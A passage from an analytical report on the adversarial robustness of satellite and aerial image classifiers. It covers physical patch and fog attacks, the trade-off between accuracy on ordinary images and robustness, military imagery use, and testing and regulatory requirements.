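The lesson about scale should also apply to classifiers, because detectors and classifiers both process the patch as a pattern of pixels. The desert result applies less well. Brown and colleagues expected patches to do less damage to detectors than to classifiers, so a patch that fails against a detector may still fool a classifier.

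For most scene classifiers, however, the patch's size matters more. At UC Merced's resolution, the desert patch would cover about 4 by 4 pixels of a 256 × 256 tile, or 0.02% of it. In a EuroSAT tile, it would be about an eighth of a pixel wide. It would take more than 300 such sheets to cover the area of one of the 22-metre digital patches that fooled UC Merced classifiers. A classifier that is given a tight crop around one object, as in Functional Map of the World, is more like the detectors in these trials and probably more vulnerable to printed patches.

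None of the three trials included a hardened model, so the digital patch tests by Rogannagari and Islam remain the closest evidence on hardened classifiers. A useful trial would run a standard and a hardened classifier on footage of a printed patch, a printed random pattern and a bare scene. Comparing the patch with the random pattern would show how much of the damage comes from the patch's design. Besides fooling the classifier, the patch would have to evade any separate patch detector the operator runs.

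### Fog as an attack

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked scene classifiers directly. Their method, FogFool, blends artificial fog into the image and adjusts the fog's pattern until the label changes. An earlier attack, in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024), used artificial clouds and did not need the network's gradients.

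They tested eight standard networks on UC Merced and on RESISC45 without its "cloud" class. These are the average attack success rates:

| Attack | UC Merced | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, any wrong label | 96.79% | 99.96% |
| White-box, chosen label | 97.67% | 99.93% |
| Transfer to five unseen networks, any wrong label | 51.58% | 83.74% |

On UC Merced, the attack succeeded slightly more often when it aimed for a chosen wrong label than when any wrong label counted. Every success at the first task is also a success at the second, so the search for any wrong label must have missed some patterns that work. PGD and AutoAttack did slightly better than FogFool on both datasets in the white-box tests where any wrong label counted.

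FogFool's advantage is how well it transfers to unseen networks. The best of seven older transfer attacks succeeded 76.25% of the time on RESISC45 and 50.60% on UC Merced, where it beat FogFool on three of the five unseen networks. FogFool's slightly higher average on UC Merced came almost entirely from AlexNet, the oldest network. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that fog transfers well because its broad, smooth shapes disturb features that many networks share.

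The pattern of the fog matters more than its density. When the researchers added fog of the same density without adjusting its pattern, most networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy. An operator who tests a classifier only on natural or randomly generated haze could therefore miss this weakness.

Zhuang and colleagues tested two defences that process the image before classification. On UC Merced, JPEG compression lowered FogFool's success rate against a ResNet-50 from 96.62% to 30.1%, only slightly higher than AutoAttack's 28.1% after the same compression. Smoothing worked less well against FogFool, which still succeeded 68.3% of the time on a DenseNet-121, while PGD's success rate fell to 23.8%. Compression stopped about two-thirds of the attacks on the ResNet-50, although the paper presents these results as evidence that fog survives common defences. An adaptive attacker would presumably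 do better. The paper does not report how either defence affected clean accuracy.

They did not test an adversarially trained model. There is little reason to expect training at 8 levels to help much, since the fog supplies more than half of each pixel's value and can change it by tens of levels. Hardening could even make results worse, as it did in Croce and colleagues' demonstration with ordinary simulated fog. Training on fog patterns designed to fool the network would be a more direct defence, but how much it would reduce accuracy is unknown.

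Zhuang and colleagues call the attack physically plausible, which describes how the images look. The attacker still has to edit the image file, because nobody can arrange real fog over a city in a chosen pattern. The attack's practical advantage over PGD is that an analyst who checks the tile may see only bad weather. An operator who already discards hazy tiles would probably discard many of these too, but would also lose genuine images taken in haze.

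### Rankings that depend on the disturbance

Mei and colleagues also compared 23 classifiers on AID, with half the images for training and half for testing. They added seven kinds of simulated natural disturbance, each at five strengths, and ran five kinds of attack. The order of the models changed with the disturbance:

| Condition | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 | Swin-T |
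| Fog | Swin-T | ResNet-101 | WideResNet-101 |
| Rain | Swin-T | Swin-S | ResNeXt-101 |
| Snow | Swin-T | Swin-S | ResNeXt-101 |
| Gaussian noise | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | Swin-T |
| Random noise | ResNeXt-50 | ViT-B/32 | ResNeXt-101 |
| PGD, white-box | ResNeXt-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNeXt-50 |

The Swin and ViT models are transformers, which rely on self-attention. The others are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

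Swin-T ranked first in all three kinds of weather but outside the top five under PGD, where ResNeXt-50 ranked first. ResNeXt-50 was outside the top five in fog. An operator would therefore choose a different model by PGD score than by performance in bad weather. DenseNet-169, which ranked second on unaltered images, was outside the top five for every natural disturbance.

This is evidence about network design more than about hardening, because all 23 were standard models. All of them had less than 0.05% accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, so ResNeXt-50 is not robust in any useful sense, even though it ranked first under PGD. The rankings also omit the gaps between models. With about 5,000 test images, two classifiers near 95% accuracy could swap places by chance if they differed by only a few tenths of a point.

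Some broader patterns are more reliable because they recur across several models. Transformers generally withstood natural disturbances better than convolutional networks, and the small convolutional networks designed for mobile devices did slightly worse than the others. Random noise, which can come from a faulty sensor, lowered classification accuracy more than simulated rain, snow or fog.

### Failure in new places

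Bad weather passes, but a classifier trained on the roofs, crops and roads of one region may keep making errors for as long as an operator uses it in another. *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* argues that poor performance in new regions matters more than attacks for most uses of overhead imagery. Mapping land cover, for instance, is neither urgent nor safety-critical, and an attacker on the ground would have to make large physical changes. The argument is reasonable for such maps but weaker for military target recognition, where an opponent has an obvious motive to attack.

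The paper's main experiment tested whether adversarial training also helps in new places. The researchers used an aerial dataset called AIRS to train networks to mark every pixel that belonged to a roof. They trained one network normally, one on attacked images, and one normally with images from two further datasets. They then tested the networks on images of Vaihingen, a town in Germany. They measured overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true roofs divided by the total area covered by either. If each covers 100 square metres and they share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%.

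| Training | AIRS | AIRS, attacked | Vaihingen | Vaihingen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 63% | 58% | 44% |
| Adversarial | 72% | 68% | 62% | 54% |
| Standard, extra datasets | 85% | 77% | 80% | 69% |

The paper concludes that robustness to attack and robustness to new places seem uncorrelated, but the figures don't fit that conclusion well. The standard network's overlap fell by 16 points in the move to Vaihingen, while the adversarially trained network's fell by only 10. Adversarial training lowered overlap by 2 points on familiar images but raised it by 4 in Vaihingen. On this evidence, the hardened network was the better choice there even without an attacker.

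The extra datasets also helped with both problems, so if anything, the two kinds of robustness rose together in this experiment. The paper states that the extra datasets gave no protection because overlap still fell by about 10 points under attack, but the falls were 8 and 11 points, compared with 11 and 14 for the standard network. Under attack, the network with extra data scored 77% and 69%, well above the adversarially trained network's 68% and 54%.

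Three networks are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the 4-point gain in Vaihingen could be chance. The attack was also weak, a single FGSM step of 2 levels. The network with extra data might lose its lead under PGD, a many-step attack, since standard models usually fail against such attacks however much data they train on. The researchers also converted every image to greyscale, which removed some of the differences between places and sensors.

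More varied data has a much clearer advantage. It raised overlap in Vaihingen by 22 points to 80%, matching a network trained on that dataset's own images. Collecting varied images is a far better choice than adversarial training for a user who expects to work in new regions and doesn't expect attacks.

The paper's object-detection tests support its conclusion better, since extra data helped mainly on clean images and the training penalty helped mainly under attack. However, those tests used new images from familiar datasets, because the detectors performed too badly on a new dataset to compare. The penalty also lowered one detector's clean score from 60 to 49, although the paper describes it as having no effect on clean data.

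Labelling roofs pixel by pixel is a different task from naming a scene, so scene classifiers need a separate test. The Functional Map of the World dataset would suit this test because its images come from many countries. Developers could train standard and hardened classifiers on images from some countries, test them on images from the others, and repeat the comparison with several country splits and several training runs. They could also train a standard classifier on more countries to see whether hardening helps more than broader training data.

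## Why users weigh accuracy on ordinary images

Hardening usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

### The break-even share of attacked images

Suppose attackers alter a share $q$ of all images. Hardening lowers accuracy by $C$ percentage points on the ordinary images and raises it by $G$ points on the attacked ones. Overall accuracy then changes by

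$$\Delta = qG - (1-q)C$$

which is a gain only if

$$q > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

The earlier break-even shares for EuroSAT and AID came from this formula, but they were for a very small network. Rogannagari and Islam's AID results are for ResNet-50, which is closer to what someone might deploy. PGD training lowered its clean accuracy by 6.86 points ($C$) and raised its accuracy under a 64-pixel patch by 41.96 points ($G$). Attackers would have to alter more than 14% of all images before the PGD-trained model made fewer errors overall.

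For MTFM, which trains a network to copy features from a clean and a robust teacher, the threshold is much lower. With PatternNet teachers, $C$ is 3.50 and $G$ is 73.00, so the break-even share is 4.6%, or about one image in 22. These are the overall accuracies at different attack rates:

| Share of images attacked | Standard | PGD training | MTFM, PatternNet teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 88.2% |
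| 1% | 90.9% | 84.5% | 88.1% |
| 5% | 87.3% | 82.9% | 87.7% |
| 20% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 86.0% |

On a million unattacked tiles a day, the PGD-trained model's 6.86-point loss in accuracy means 68,600 more errors, added to the 82,700 that the standard model already makes. Attackers would have to alter about 140,000 of the million tiles every day before the PGD-trained model made no more errors than the standard one. MTFM would add 35,000 errors a day.

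A million a day is a realistic scale for a large user. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025), said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that it uses AI to sift through millions of detections a day. These are detected objects rather than labelled tiles, but errors add up in the same way. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If the number of images tripled and the number of attacks stayed the same, $q$ would fall to a third of its present value, and the case for hardening every classifier would weaken.

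### When an attacked error costs more

The formula gives every error the same weight, but an attacker will usually choose to alter the images that matter most. If an error on an attacked image costs $w$ times as much as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{C}{C+wG}$$

The threshold falls almost in proportion to $w$. Here it is for the same two models, as the number of attacked tiles per million:

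| Relative cost of an attacked error, $w$ | PGD training | MTFM, PatternNet teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,500 | 45,800 |
| 10 | 16,100 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 1,630 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 163 | 48 |

A user with a rough estimate of the attack rate can calculate how much more harmful an error on an attacked tile must be than an ordinary error to justify a defense. With 100 attacked tiles in a million, it would have to be about 1,600 times as harmful to justify PGD training, and about 480 times as harmful to justify MTFM. Those ratios are plausible if most ordinary errors are harmless, as when a land-cover map shows a pasture as cropland.

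They are less plausible where ordinary errors are dangerous too. When Whitworth announced NGA's accreditation scheme for AI models, he linked good models to positive identification, the military requirement to be sure what a target is. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) quotes him as saying that a mistake might lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". Mislabelling a school as a barracks is just as dangerous whether an attacker or an ordinary error causes it. For targeting, $w$ may therefore be close to 1 for the errors that matter most, and even small losses of clean accuracy matter.

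An average can hide a large loss on one class, so a user who mainly needs to find airports should calculate $C$ and $G$ from airport tiles and from the tiles that the model wrongly labels "airport". AID has so few test images per class that these figures would be rough.

### How far to trust the threshold

The gain $G$ depends on the attack used to measure it, and Rogannagari and Islam did not design a patch against the MTFM model itself. If such a patch lowered MTFM's accuracy from 76.97% to 30%, the threshold would rise from 4.6% to 12%. If it lowered accuracy to 10%, the threshold would rise to 37%. A defence that an adaptive attacker can break completely gains almost nothing and still lowers accuracy on clean images.

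Sampling error matters most when $C$ is small. With EuroSAT teachers, MTFM's loss of 1.72 points gives a threshold of 2.3%. If the true loss were two points higher, the threshold would be nearly 5%. If the true loss were zero, hardening would be worthwhile at any attack rate.

The formula also assumes that hardening doesn't change how often attackers try. Suppose they would alter 10% of images if the user ran the standard model, which would leave it with 82.95% overall accuracy. The PGD-trained model would have 80.98% at the same attack rate. But if the defence deterred half of the attacks, the PGD-trained model's accuracy would rise to 82.92%, almost matching the standard model's. Attackers would be deterred only if they knew about the defence and believed that it worked. They might also switch to another form of deception, such as decoys, which hardening doesn't address.

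### Will attacks become common?

No one seems to have published an estimate of how often attackers try to fool the satellite and aerial image classifiers now in use. The argument about future attack rates therefore relies on what armed forces say, train for and have reason to do.

Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target*, an article in the national security publication Lawfare, that the growth of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They note that the United States has used the Maven Smart System, a military AI platform, for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI systems to support decisions. The more an army relies on automated analysis, the more its opponent gains from corrupting the data, and one successful method might work against many users of the same system.

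There is some evidence that armed forces are preparing for this. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe how China's army trains its troops in "counter-AI warfare", including how to change the way vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. This is close to the physical attacks on overhead imagery described earlier, and it suggests that attacks in a war with China would be deliberate and widespread. The training doesn't show that such attacks would succeed, and the field trials with printed patches had mixed results.

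Adversarial training protects against altered images that reach a finished model, but some of the expected attacks target the training data instead. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, expects opponents to try this against US intelligence and surveillance systems, where a classifier trained on contaminated terrain data might misread the battlefield. If an attacker has corrupted the training labels, adversarial training may only teach the network to give the wrong label more reliably. Poisoning is a good reason to check where training data comes from, but it shouldn't count towards $q$ in the formula.

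Even a determined opponent would alter only a tiny share of the images that a large user processes, because most overhead imagery shows places where nobody has a reason to attack the classifier. An army that disguised 500 vehicles, each in a different tile, would affect 0.05% of a million tiles, about a ninetieth of MTFM's break-even share. By hardening the classifier, the user would accept 35,000 additional errors a day to avoid 365. An opponent could also defeat both standard and hardened models by simpler means, such as parking the vehicles under a roof.

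If every tile passed through one server, an intruder who compromised it could raise $q$, the share of images altered, from zero to 100% overnight. Hardening would then be valuable, but the intruder might prefer to replace the images with older ones, which hardening would not prevent. Better control of the files would stop both attacks.

Accuracy on ordinary images matters more for a classifier that labels everything than for one that watches a few contested places, where attacks are more common. The same user can have both needs. Suppose 20,000 of the million daily tiles show a war zone, and an opponent alters a fifth of those. The overall attack rate is 0.4%, far below the threshold, but the rate within the war zone is 20%, well above it. Using MTFM everywhere would cause 34,860 more errors a day on ordinary tiles and prevent 2,920 on attacked ones. Using it only in the war zone would cause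 560 and still prevent 2,920.

### What buyers, testers and regulators ask for

In 2024, NGA launched a pilot programme, AGAIM, to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence. According to its launch statement, accreditation evaluates the "robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). A developer could have thorough procedures and still produce a model that fails under attack. DefenseScoop described the aim differently, as a new government standard for assessing the "robustness and reliability" of computer vision models. The launch statement mentions neither a minimum clean accuracy nor an attack test, though the detailed criteria could include either.

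Whitworth later said that NGA had developed criteria for a model card, a standard description of a model. He said accreditation should assure users of a model's "integrity and precision" and its compliance with security rules. He also told ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, that the agency wanted no "hobby shops", and stressed reliable training data and tested processes. These statements allow for adversarial testing but don't require it.

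The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods for planning and carrying out tests. A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more broadly. Both concern developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the system. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and provides procedures for later tests under realistic conditions. Because this guidance covers so many kinds of system, it is unlikely to set a single accuracy figure. A minimum for a particular classifier would normally come from that programme's own requirements.

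Guidance has an effect only if someone has the staff and time to follow it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach, says in *Business of Military AI* that the department has sharply curtailed its testing and evaluation of major weapons systems. If testers have to choose, they may well drop adversarial tests first, because those need specialists and a new attack for each defence, while measuring clean accuracy needs only a set of labelled images.

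Clean accuracy on a test set is also an imperfect measure of what users want. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. It recommends that programme offices work out their measures early with testers and operators. For a satellite or aerial image classifier, these groups could decide which errors matter, how much worse an error is when an attack causes it, and how much clean accuracy operators would accept losing.

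NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks and describes the known defences and their limits. It is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy or test. It warns that a system optimised for robustness may be less accurate, and leaves each organisation to decide whether to put robustness or accuracy first.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these documents that makes resistance to adversarial examples a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning. The article doesn't specify a minimum figure or a particular attack. A buyer can't work out $C$ from the instructions alone, because the supplier doesn't have to state how accurate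 a standard version of the model would be.

Few overhead classifiers are likely to fall under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Ordinary land-cover mapping isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though a classifier used as a safety component of a gas or electricity network could be. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which have the most obvious attackers. As passed in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers should check the amended text for their date.

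| Document | Minimum clean accuracy | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| NGA accreditation, launch statement | None named | None named |
| US defence test guidance | Normally left to each programme | Adversarial testing listed as a method for autonomous systems |
| NIST taxonomy | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None, but suppliers must declare accuracy | None prescribed, but suppliers must address adversarial examples where appropriate |

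### What buyers have actually decided

There seems to be no public case of a buyer rejecting a hardened classifier of overhead images because it was less accurate on ordinary images, or of a buyer choosing one and publishing the resulting loss of accuracy.

The documented decisions concern AI models in general. By May 2025, NGA had accredited two models, one used in its own Maven programme and one developed by another intelligence organisation. Maven had 20,000 active users by then, more than four times as many as in March 2024. In 2026 the agency opened a campaign to accredit industry's computer vision models, which *GEOINT 2026* (SpaceWatch.Global, 2026) reported would run through 21 July. In Europe, *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland's military had signed a contract with the Polish company SATIM for software that analyses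 radar satellite images automatically. These decisions show that demand is growing, but none is a documented choice between a standard and a hardened version of the same model.

The claim that users refuse hardened models is therefore an inference. Bunzel makes the argument most directly, suggesting that a business might accept a two-point loss of accuracy as insurance against attacks, while a ten-point loss could make the model unusable. This is a reasonable guess, but Bunzel gives no example of a business that made this choice. By this standard, MTFM's losses on AID would be close to acceptable and the PGD-trained model's would be doubtful. No fixed limit suits everyone, because under the break-even formula a ten-point loss could be worth accepting where attacks are frequent and very harmful.

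The way agencies buy models could also favour clean accuracy. NGA's campaign offers companies a 90-day validation process, and accredited models could have an advantage in competing for contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). If such a process scored models only on ordinary images, a company that submitted the PGD-trained ResNet-50 would score almost seven points lower than a competitor that submitted the standard one. Companies would have little reason to harden their models unless the buyer also scored robustness.

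The lack of documented refusals is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter to buyers. Intelligence agencies rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a product, and a developer who sees a large drop in accuracy may never offer the hardened version for sale. Perhaps few buyers have even considered hardening. Interviews with buyers, or a tender that asked for both versions, would help distinguish these explanations.

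### Running a standard and a hardened model side by side

The simplest way to use both models is to run the hardened one where attacks are likely and the standard one elsewhere, as in the war-zone example. This needs little extra computing, but the user has to predict where attacks will happen, and an opponent who learns where the hardened model is used can attack elsewhere.

Alternatively, the user can run both models on every tile, keep the standard model's label by default, and treat disagreement as a possible sign of attack. Unlike mixing the two models' outputs, this leaves the decision to an analyst. The drawback, as with screening, is false alarms.

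The AID results give limits on how many alarms there would be. The standard model is right on 91.73% of ordinary tiles and the MTFM model with PatternNet teachers on 88.23%, so they must disagree on at least 3.5%. They would disagree on at most about 20%, if they never made an error on the same tile. A million ordinary tiles a day would therefore produce between 35,000 and 200,000 alarms. Checking them at two minutes each would take analysts at least 1,170 hours a day.

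Checking whether the two models disagree would detect at least 73% of the attacked tiles in that test, because the patch fools the standard model far more often than the hardened one. Both models could give the attacker's chosen label on at most 9.7% of the tiles. An adaptive attacker would design a patch against both models at once and would probably get more tiles through, though such a patch is harder to make.

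Checking every disagreement is impractical at that scale, but a user could check only those at important sites. With a watch list of 2,000 tiles, the two models would raise between 70 and 400 false alarms a day, which would take an analyst about 2 to 13 hours to check. The user could also prioritize the classes an attacker is most likely to want to hide, for example by sending a tile for review when the hardened model labels it "airport" and the standard model doesn't. If only the watch list went through both networks, the computing needed for a million tiles would rise by just 0.2%.
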